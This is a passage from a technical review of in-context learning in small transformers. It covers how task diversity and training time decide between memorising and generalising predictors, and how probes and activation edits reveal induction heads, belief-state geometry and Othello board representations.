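The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns, where its expected loss on the third ball is 0.09 bits lower than the generalizing predictor's. But it can be badly wrong on a new urn. If an urn that is 60% red produces six reds and four blues, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.89, while the generalizing predictor gives it 7/12, or 0.58.

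### A threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with both predictors while varying task diversity, the number $D$ of distinct tasks in the training data. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. A sequence contains up to 16 pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y_j=w\cdot x_j$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The generator fixes the $D$ tasks at the start but draws new inputs and noise for every sequence.

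Both predictors estimate $w$ from the pairs so far and multiply the estimate by the new input. The memorizing predictor averages the training tasks, weighted by how well each one fits:

$$\hat w_M=\sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

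$$\hat w_G=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

With one coefficient and a single pair (2, 4), least squares gives 2 and ridge regression gives $8/4.25=1.88$. If the only training tasks had coefficients 1.5 and −1, the memorizing predictor would give 1.5, because −1 fits the pair far worse.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did as well as the memorizing predictor on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor. This change was gradual, but a threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues used larger batches to increase the number of sequences per task. With up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra sequences favoured memorizing, as one would expect, but from $2^{15}$ onwards they brought the network closer to ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks, even the smallest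 batch size gave the network nearly 4,000 sequences per task.

Beyond the threshold, the networks' training loss stayed above that of the memorizing predictor. Although the memorizing predictor is the target of training, these networks learned a different one that works better on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian with respect to the tasks in the training set.

Two results suggest that the network was not just memorising the training tasks imprecisely. First, it did better than a blurred version of the memorising predictor, which replaced each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks, even when the size of the cloud was chosen to work best on new tasks. Second, the threshold rose only from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks as the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possibilities grows exponentially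 with the number of coefficients.

Whether more training would eventually undo the generalisation is harder to establish. A smaller transformer had its threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The time to this turning point grew roughly in proportion to $D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, no turning point appeared within two million updates, although the formula predicts one by then. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence of a real difference in how the networks learn. But the formula already fails below the threshold, and the learning rate fell in the second half of every run, which could have delayed a turning point.

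### In-context learning that fades

Singh and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and trained for much longer. They used Chan and colleagues' character task with 1,600 characters and only bursty sequences, so a network could always answer either by looking up the label in the sequence or from memory. Most of their runs lasted 50 million updates, compared with 500,000 for Chan and colleagues. Test accuracy at looking up new labels rose to a peak and then declined, even though looking up was enough to solve every training sequence.

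Their tentative explanation for the decline is that attention always gives a little weight to the wrong characters, so memorised labels can eventually give a slightly lower loss. They did not test this, but they did test whether looking up and memorising compete for space in the vectors that pass through the network. Networks with wider vectors looked up labels more accurately at the peak and lost the ability more slowly. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies, extra width consistently helped memorising but not looking up. The slower decline in wide networks was therefore probably due to reduced competition rather than better lookup.

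They also penalised large weights in one part of the network at a time. The penalty reduced fading when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not to attention, which fits the idea that feed-forward layers store the memorised labels. A moderate penalty on all the weights stopped the fading throughout training, though the network then memorised little or nothing. Fading is in this sense the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later.

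Depth had no consistent effect. Using more characters delayed the decline. The decline also occurred when the images were replaced with vectors from the vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of language models. Each configuration was run with only two seeds, but both gave similar results.

### A map over task diversity and training time

Wurgaft and colleagues combined the two lines of work by varying task diversity and training time together. They trained small transformers on three kinds of task, with $D$ ranging from 4 to 4,096 and usually 100,000 updates:

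- **Urns.** Each urn has 8, 12 or 16 colours of ball. The memorizing predictor weights each training urn by the probability that it would produce the balls seen so far. The generalizing predictor gives colour $k$ the probability $(n_k+1)/(n+m)$, where $n_k$ counts the balls of that colour, $n$ all the balls and $m$ the colours. (The paper prints the denominator as the sequence length, which would make the probabilities sum to more than one.)
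- **Regression.** The task and both predictors have the same form as those of Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification.** Each of $D$ items is a random vector with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of some items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of them, $q$, and must give its label. The memorizing predictor compares $q$ with the original training items and ignores the context. It gives item $w_i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-1.5m\,\|q-w_i/\sqrt{1.5}\|^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the vectors and 1.5 reflects the amount of noise. The generalizing predictor compares $q$ with each noisy copy $\tilde w_i$ in the context, using the weight $\exp(-0.9m\,\|q-\tilde w_i/1.5\|^2)$. Each predictor then takes the share of the total weight on items labelled 1 as the probability of that label.

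To place a network $h$ between the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$, they use relative distance,

$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a network identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor. In the example with two urns, a network that gives red 0.80 differs by 0.05 from the generalizing predictor's 0.75 and by 0.09 from the memorizing predictor's 0.89. The two predictors are 0.14 apart, so the relative distance is $\frac12(1-0.04/0.14)=0.36$, and the network is nearer the generalizing predictor. For urns, Wurgaft and colleagues measure $d$ by the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, which gives 0.32.

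The resulting maps have two regions. With few tasks, the network is close to the memorizing predictor almost from the start. With many, it stays close to the generalizing predictor for all or nearly all of the run. With an intermediate number, it generalizes first and memorizes later. Researchers see the boundary between the regions as a threshold when they vary the number of tasks and stop every run at the same time, and as fading when they fix the number of tasks and keep training.

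### Loss against complexity

Why would a network generalise first if memorising gives a lower training loss? Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training acts like Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, with a starting preference for simple ones. They call the approach rational analysis, a term from cognitive science for explaining behaviour as the best response to the available data under stated constraints. The network's predictions should then be a weighted average:

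$$h=p\,M+(1-p)\,G,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of updates, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is than the other predictor's on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program for each, but this can't be computed, so the researchers compress each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression tools and use the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file grows with $D$ because it must store every training task, while the other predictor's file stays the same size.

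Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the networks' behaviour. The parameter $\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of updates grows, $\beta$ adjusts how strongly complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the loss advantage.

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L=0.05$ and the whole complexity term is 5. At the start, $\eta=-5$ and the memorizing predictor has a weight of less than 1%. Its weight is 18% after 4,900 updates, 50% after 10,000 and 88% after 19,600. The moment of equal weight is

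$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If adding tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the loss advantage, $N^*$ rises from 10,000 to 160,000. The training time before generalisation fades should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks.

### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three parameters on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and tested it on the rest. They did this for 72 maps, each covering 11 training runs, with network width, sequence length and task size varying between maps. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. The average rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the average agreement for classification was 0.92. The calculated weight $p$ correlated with relative distance at 0.98 or above in all three settings. An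 earlier method by Park and colleagues fits the weights separately at every point, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

These results are impressive for three parameters, but the held-out combinations come from the same maps as the fitted ones, so most of them are probably close to combinations used in the fit. Predicting when generalisation fades at higher task diversity is a harder test. In the urn setting, the researchers trained networks for up to 2 million updates with 256 tasks and up to 10 million with 512. The time generalisation took to fade grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, but the last two observed times deviated from the formula because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

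The formula also implies that generalization eventually fades whenever memorizing has a lower loss, even with a very large number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore say they have refuted the claim that beyond the threshold a network only becomes more like ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors, but the memorizing one faster, so the relative distance rose. For example, suppose the two predictors are 0.15 apart. If a network's distance from the generalizing predictor falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and its distance from the memorizing one falls from 0.20 to 0.14, its relative distance rises from 0.17 to 0.30, even though it has become more like the generalizing predictor.

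This is compatible with the results of Raventós and colleagues, who measured only the distance to ridge regression, but it casts doubt on the inference that such a network would never memorise. However, 512 tasks may not be beyond the threshold as originally defined. Wurgaft and colleagues treat a network as past the threshold if it keeps generalising for 100,000 updates. The original criterion was that more data bring the network closer to ridge regression. The smaller transformer in the 2023 experiments needed at least 2,048 tasks to meet that criterion, though its tasks were noisier.

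### Four strategies for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task with more than two plausible strategies and examined the networks' internal workings. Each training sequence is drawn from one of a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next state.

The network can memorise the chains or generalise, and it can use the frequency of either single states or neighbouring pairs. Combining these choices gives four reference predictors. In the sequence ABABABABAB, the states A and B are equally common, so single-state frequencies make them equally likely to come next. Pair frequencies favour A, because A has followed B every time.

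The networks reproduced a pattern that Park and colleagues described in 2024. At first, the networks generalised from single frequencies. With few chains, they then memorised, using single frequencies and then gradually pairs. With many chains, they switched abruptly to generalising from pairs. With an intermediate number of chains, they generalised from pairs for a while and later memorised.

Gibson and colleagues traced the computation by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with an average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Generalising from pairs relies on an induction head, two attention layers that find earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieve what followed them. Memorising uses a different circuit, in which the first layer encodes each neighbouring pair, the second layer's attention averages these codes over the sequence, and the last feed-forward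 layer combines the average with the current state to predict the next one. The average acts as a label for the chain. When the researchers replaced it with the average from a sequence generated by another chain, the network predicted according to that other chain.

The analysis also explains how the induction head begins to form. In a random ten-state chain, the probability of being back in the same state after two steps is 10.8% on average, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than an arbitrary earlier one, so the gradient pushes the first layer to attend to it, as the induction head requires. As the theory predicted, removing this short-range correlation from a simplified transformer's training data made the attention grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

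They find two thresholds. One is at about 94 chains, where the outcome depends on whether the induction head or the memorising circuit predicts better early in training. The better predictor gets more weight in the output and therefore larger gradients, and the other circuit's learning slows down. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Above 94 chains, the induction head therefore predicts better early on, but memorising can still take over later because its loss is lower.

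Gibson and colleagues expect that above a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, memorising never takes over. Below it, the delay before memorising took over grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains should quadruple the delay. They attribute the threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the averaged code into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. But the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from networks that did memorise, a second method gives about 5,000, and no finite run can show that a network would never memorise.

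### Can two predictors miss a third strategy?

Relative distance can be computed even when the network resembles neither predictor. In the urn example, an untrained network that gives red a probability of 0.5 differs by 0.25 from the generalizing predictor and by 0.39 from the memorizing one. Its relative distance is 0, the same as if it generalized perfectly. With the KL measure the value is negative, and Wurgaft and colleagues set such values to 0. Because relative distance can be misleading when the network resembles neither predictor, they exclude the earliest checkpoints and keep only those at which a blend of the two predictors comes close to the network's output.

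With more than two colours, a network can also be equally far from both predictors without lying between them. Its relative distance is then 0.5, the same as for an even blend. The distances to each predictor, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report, can reveal such a case, as can a reference predictor for the missing strategy, if someone has thought of that strategy. The Markov networks that rely on single frequencies would still get a value on a scale between the two pair-based predictors, but it would not describe what they do.

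The classification task has a similar gap. Its memorizing predictor stores the original items but does not use the context, and its generalizing predictor relies only on the noisy copies in the context. An ideal predictor for the training data would use the context to narrow down the candidates and the stored items to remove the noise, so it would have a lower loss than either. Singh and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their networks combined memory and context in a similar way. Adding this third predictor to the classification maps would show whether it accounts for some of the weaker agreement there.

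### Does "rational" explain the change?

The strongest support for the loss-complexity account is that it predicts behaviour across the entire map from properties of the data and the two predictors. It also predicted the shape of the growth in fading time, which a description made after the fact would not have done.

But the quantities that represent the network are fitted, and the fit needed a correction in three classification conditions, where networks memorised small sets of items more readily than the formula predicted. This may be because copying from the context is hard for a transformer to learn, even though the compressed code for it is short. For these conditions, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five, which improved the fit. With a constant learning rate, networks also failed to memorise fully, which the formula doesn't predict. Gradually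 lowering the rate sometimes removed the discrepancy, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 initial warm-up updates and failed with 5,000.

The derivation also treats $\gamma$ as a constant, even though it defines $\gamma$ by dividing by a predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with the number of tasks. The formula is best seen as a successful summary of how these networks trade loss against complexity. Calling the trade rational adds little unless researchers can determine the constraints independently, for example by fitting the parameters at some network widths and predicting the maps at others. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ declined exponentially with the width of the feed-forward layers, but they list only three widths.

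### What circuit competition predicts

Near a boundary, the loss-complexity formula predicts the same blend of strategies for every network with the same $N$ and $D$. If circuits compete and an early lead reinforces itself, networks should instead split into two groups according to their starting weights. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds on the same 94 chains. Each network either formed an induction head fairly early or had not formed one after 50,000 updates. A smooth formula could match the average of such networks without describing any individual network.

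They also slowed the learning of the induction head by shrinking one part of the gradient, without changing the data or the architecture. The first threshold roughly doubled. Shrinking the gradient doesn't change the loss or code length of any reference predictor, so the loss-complexity account could explain this result only if its parameters were refitted. In another experiment, they sped up memorising by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This result is less useful for distinguishing the accounts, because the extra information also makes memorising simpler.

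These experiments concern the first threshold, where networks that use single frequencies either memorise or form an induction head. They don't show that the same race determines when generalisation later fades. Fading also occurs in one-layer transformers trained on urns, which never form induction heads, so an explanation based on induction heads can't cover every case.

The effect of network size could help decide between the accounts, but the results conflict. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward layers led to more memorising, which they interpret as a weaker penalty on complexity. Singh and colleagues found that wider vectors made in-context learning last longer, which they attribute to reduced competition. The results might differ because Singh and colleagues widened the shared space through which circuits communicate, not the layers that store memories. However, Raventós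 and colleagues also widened the vectors in their smaller transformer, and its threshold rose, so it memorised at higher task diversity. Widening each part separately on both the character task and the regression task would show whether the effect depends on the part or on the task.

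## Linking predictions to what happens inside the network

Explanations of why networks memorise or generalise often depend on what competes inside the network, which predictions alone can't reveal. When the generator is known, the researcher knows the hidden variables behind every sequence and can check what a probe reads from the network's activations against them. The researcher can also use the reference predictor to calculate how an internal change should affect the network's prediction, for example when an edit makes the network treat a red-heavy urn as a blue-heavy one.

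### Decodable, used and necessary

A probe is a simple model trained to read a known quantity out of a network's activations. In the urn task, it could be a linear regression from the activations to the number of red balls so far. If the probe is accurate on sequences it wasn't trained on, the count is decodable, but the network may not use it. The balls are in the input, and even an untrained network passes a scrambled copy of the input through its layers. The probe therefore needs to do clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one to show that training made the count easier to decode.

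A network uses the count encoded in its activations if changing that count changes its prediction. Suppose a network has seen three red and three blue balls and gives red a probability of 4/8. If a researcher edits the activations to encode five reds out of six, the probability should rise to 6/8. A rise to exactly 6/8 is much better evidence that the network uses the count than a change of any other size, because almost any damage to the activations alters the output.

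The count is necessary if the network does worse without it. A network might keep two copies of the count and rely on the second when the first is missing. The first copy would then be used but not necessary. Something one network needs may also be unnecessary for the task, since another network may solve it differently.

### How an induction head works

The induction heads that Gibson and colleagues found can continue a repeated pattern, so after a, b, c, a, they predict b. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task to separate this ability from ordinary knowledge of which characters tend to follow each other.

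One synthetic task generates sequences using the frequencies of character pairs in a small collection of Shakespeare's text, which has 65 distinct characters. The generator uses these frequencies to choose what follows each character, except for a few trigger characters. At the start of each sequence, it picks an output character for each trigger, and that output always follows the trigger in that sequence. For example, b might always follow a in one sequence, while q always follows a in the next. A network can store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it has to find the trigger pairs in the context because they change between sequences.

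If the triggers are the same in all sequences, the correct prediction is certain from a trigger's second appearance on. A two-layer transformer got over 99% of these predictions right, and a one-layer transformer about 55%. When the triggers also changed between sequences, the two-layer transformer's accuracy was 95%. Part of that shortfall may be unavoidable, because a single occurrence of a pair doesn't show whether its first character is a trigger.

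For a sequence that contains a, b and later a again, the circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, the position of b attends to the position just before it and copies a recoded version of a into its own vector. That vector now contains both b and the fact that a came before it.
2. In the second layer, the position of the latest a searches for a vector containing the recoded a, and finds the one at b.
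3. It copies b from there and gives it the highest score as the next character.

A single layer has no equivalent of the first step, so the vector at b contains no information about a that the later position could use.

Bietti and colleagues describe each weight matrix in this circuit as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors $(u_i,v_i)$ as

$$W=\sum_i v_i u_i^\top.$$

If the vectors are random and have many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular. With 128 dimensions, the dot product of two different vectors is typically about 0.09 in size, while the dot product of a vector with itself is about 1. Multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ therefore returns roughly $v_i$. The first layer's attention matrix has to pair each position with the one before it. The second layer's attention matrix has to pair each trigger with its recoded form, and the output matrix has to pair each copied character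 with its score.

Bietti and colleagues could list these pairs in advance, so throughout training they could measure what share of them each matrix returned correctly. Unlike restricted loss, these measures don't require a fully trained network.

### Holding parts of a circuit fixed

Bietti and colleagues fixed most of a simplified network at its random starting values and trained only the three matrices above to see which the network learned first. It learned the pairs in the output matrix first, then those in the second layer's attention matrix, then those in the first layer's.

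The output matrix learns to copy before attention settles on the right place. Early in training, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer receives only an average of the whole sequence. This average gives poor predictions, but it always contains the right output character, while other characters are no more common than usual, so gradient updates train the output matrix to copy. Attending to the right place reduces the loss only once copying works.

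They tested this by freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 updates. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs, while the output matrix learned them even with both attention matrices frozen. The second layer's attention was also easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the other way round, though learning both together seemed to help. Removing parts from the finished network could not have shown this, because the complete circuit needs all three matrices regardless of the order in which they formed. In 2024, Singh and colleagues also held part of a circuit fixed during training. Honarvar's suppression of weight directions is a similar experiment, but it blocks movements found in an earlier run rather than parts with a known function.

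The order may not apply to every induction head. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chains, a short-range correlation led the first layer to attend to the previous position early on. Bietti and colleagues' trigger pairs do not help in this way. Their simplified network also starts with fixed random recodings, which an ordinary transformer would have to learn. When they added a layer for the ordinary pairs and trained it jointly with the others, the network learned those pairs much earlier than the induction head. Having fewer triggers, or only rare ones, slowed the learning of the induction head, probably because the output matrix then received fewer useful examples.

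### The shape of a belief

Besides carrying out a procedure, as an induction head does, a network may need to track a quantity, such as the probability of each hidden state. In the earlier example, where someone secretly switches between two urns, the optimal predictor's belief is a single number, the probability that the current urn is the red-heavy one. That belief can be drawn as a point on a line. With three hidden states, the belief is three probabilities that sum to one, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state.

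Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another. If the belief is the row vector $\eta$, seeing $x$ changes it to

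$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle into a smaller part of itself. Repeating these updates in every possible order produces copies within copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer to the three correct probabilities. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in detail. The shape appeared gradually during training. It was also clear when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the sets of three probabilities among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map can't produce the shape from arbitrary activations.

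Mess3 is still a weak test of whether a network holds beliefs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the belief in Mess3 is a linear function of the correct next-token probabilities. The last layer has to supply the scores for those probabilities, so any network that predicts well will contain some version of the triangle there, however it reached its prediction.

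Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun. The observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third, so its belief after a 0 differs from its belief after a 1, even though the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. Distances between the beliefs read out of the network agreed closely with distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) and much less closely with distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

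However, the map worked only when it used the activations of all layers together. A network can spread its beliefs over several layers, but combining the layers also gives the regression more inputs to fit with. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used the beliefs. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require a linear representation, although training tends to produce one.

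### How attention approximates the update

Updating a belief one token at a time doesn't suit a transformer, which processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 and found a different fractal in its activations before the feed-forward part. To a good approximation, attention starts from the belief before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token. The correction shrinks by a constant factor for each step further back the token is.

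Adding separate corrections can come close to the exact probability, but it ignores how one piece of evidence affects the weight of another. In the two-urn example, a red ball alone raises the probability of the red-heavy urn from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of +0.3. One step later, the possible switch reduces this correction to +0.24. If the second ball is blue, its own correction is −0.3, and adding both to 0.5 gives 0.44, close to the exact 0.416. But if the second ball is also red, the total is 1.04, which is not a possible probability, while the exact value is 0.92. In Piotrowski and colleagues' networks, the feed-forward part turns the first fractal into one that closely matches the correct beliefs.

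### Editing beliefs

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether networks use beliefs about hidden states. Their data came from two interacting agents, each with its own hidden states and each taking the other's output as input. If the agents start out independent, the best predictor can track a separate belief for each agent instead of a probability for every combination of their states. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer with $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

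The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that another sequence would have produced, and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. They compared the new output with the exact Bayesian prediction for the edited pair of beliefs. The edits reduced the KL divergence between the two by about 98% relative to an edit with no effect. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. A known generator makes this kind of test possible because it provides a full probability distribution as the target, not just an expected direction of change. The same edits did not work well for some other processes to which the theory also applies.

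When there are many hidden processes, keeping a separate belief about each one takes far fewer dimensions than tracking every combination of their states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and encoded each combination of their outputs as a single token, giving a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes $5\times2=10$. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations, even in networks with room for all 242.

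They interpret this as a preference for splitting the world into parts. The output layer may explain some of the result. The log-probabilities of independent events add up, so the correct scores for all 432 tokens vary in at most 12 dimensions, and a network that represented only those scores would also look factored. Their experiments with dependent processes are more informative, because separate tracking loses accuracy there, but the networks still learned it first and added dimensions only gradually.

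Balcells and colleagues looked for belief shapes in six openly available language models not trained on hidden Markov models. They gave these networks sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such models. For each one, the best layer gave an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Their main model has 4,096 activations per layer, so a linear map could fit their 1,000 fitting positions exactly whatever the targets were, and only the score on held-out positions is informative. Even there, a high score doesn't require long-range tracking, since for three of the four families, sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one also gave surprisingly high scores.

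The stronger evidence is the difference between such controls and the real sequences, which was larger where the theory predicted it would be. Replacing the models' beliefs moved their predictions towards the new beliefs, but substituting random beliefs did not. Every belief implies next-token probabilities, however, so those probabilities may account for the effect. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of a belief affects predictions of later tokens.

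### The board in Othello-GPT

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position exactly, so the optimal belief is that position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. It consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network had to learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

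The network's most likely move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Memorising whole games can't explain this result, though the network may have seen some of the same boards in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

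They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The average board is about 53% full, so a probe that knew which squares were occupied and guessed the colours would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. This is close to the error rate for a network with random weights. Occupied squares are easy to find because their names appear in the list of moves, while the colours depend on all the flips. The linear probes on the trained networks did only slightly better, so Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was not linear.

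Whether a linear probe can read the board from the network's activations depends on how the discs are labelled. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let $m$ be +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) is then the product $mt$, which no linear function of $m$ and $t$ can equal. The network had organised the board by player, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both. Even when researchers know the hidden variable, a probe can miss its representation if they label the variable differently from how the network encodes it.

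To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from before the change. The network's predictions shifted toward the moves that were legal on the altered board. Editing so many layers leaves some doubt about where the network uses the board, but the linear version later allowed researchers to control the predictions just by adding vectors.

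A network's depth can also affect whether it uses a board state that a probe can decode. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can find the board state even in a one-layer network trained on Othello, but that only deeper networks use it to make predictions.

### A world model or many local rules?

Researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT found that some follow narrow rules, a less elegant mechanism than the term "world model" suggests. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Other neurons recognise specific patterns that make a particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to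 search for such neurons systematically.

A transformer's limited depth helps explain why it works this way. With only eight layers for up to 60 moves, it can't update the board move by move, for the same reason that it can't run the forward algorithm step by step. Using many partial rules that correct each other is one way to work out the flips largely in parallel.

These findings are compatible with the edits, which show that the network's later layers use a representation of the board. The neurons show how the earlier layers may compute it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to several other language models and presents the results as stronger evidence for a world model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, also counts Othello-GPT as having an internal model of the game. Someone who thinks such a model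 must be a compact set of rules that works equally well everywhere on the board could accept all the measurements and still disagree that the network has one.

Researchers can test whether the network uses one general flipping rule or separate rules for each location. They could build boards with the same pattern in common and rare locations and compare the network's errors. A general rule would work equally well in every row, but separate rules could fail where the training games contained few examples.

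### Predicting orbits without a force law

Orbital mechanics is even harder to study because researchers must determine whether a network has learned a law, not just the current state. Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network could predict trajectories accurately without learning the force law that produced them.

A circular orbit shows how this is possible. If a planet moves through the same angle $\omega$ between observations, each coordinate, measured from the star, obeys

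$$x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_t-x_{t-1}.$$

With 12 observations per orbit, the multiplier $2\cos\omega$ is 1.732. If the last two values are 1 and 0.866, the next is $1.732 \times 0.866 - 1 \approx 0.5$, and the one after that is $1.732 \times 0.5 - 0.866 = 0$. A network that estimates this multiplier from earlier positions can predict the orbit indefinitely without representing a mass or a force.

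Its predictions nevertheless imply the right acceleration. Rearranging the formula gives $x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}=-0.268\,x_t$, which is a pull towards the star. Under Newton's law, the strength of that pull also depends on the star's mass and on distance in the same way for every orbit. A network can predict undisturbed orbits just as accurately by fitting a separate multiplier to each one, without learning this connection.

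A sudden push to the planet would show whether a network uses the law of gravity or only fits curves. Someone who knows the law can work out the strength of the star's pull from the old orbit and then predict the new orbit at once. A network that only fits curves needs new observations first. The length of the context should matter too. A network can fit the curve from a long record, but when the context contains only the last few positions on an elliptical orbit, a rule that relates distance to acceleration would help more.

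A failure to find the force in the activations is also hard to interpret because, as Shai and colleagues note for hidden Markov models, infinitely many different generators can produce exactly the same data. A network can therefore predict perfectly without containing the variables that the researcher happened to use in the program. They deal with this by comparing the network with a minimal description of the past information that helps predict the future. For orbits, that description would include positions and velocities. But to find out whether the network has learned the law, a researcher also has to test whether it applies one rule across different systems.

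### Testing the tools themselves

Researchers can also use a network whose contents are known to test an interpretability method. Hand-written weights provide a firmer standard for this than knowing the generator, because a trained network may have found an unexpected solution. For example, the hand-built network for the two-random-bits task predicts perfectly, so it must have the information it needs, but a linear probe would not find the belief shape. A researcher who relied on that probe alone could wrongly conclude that the network does not track the hidden state.

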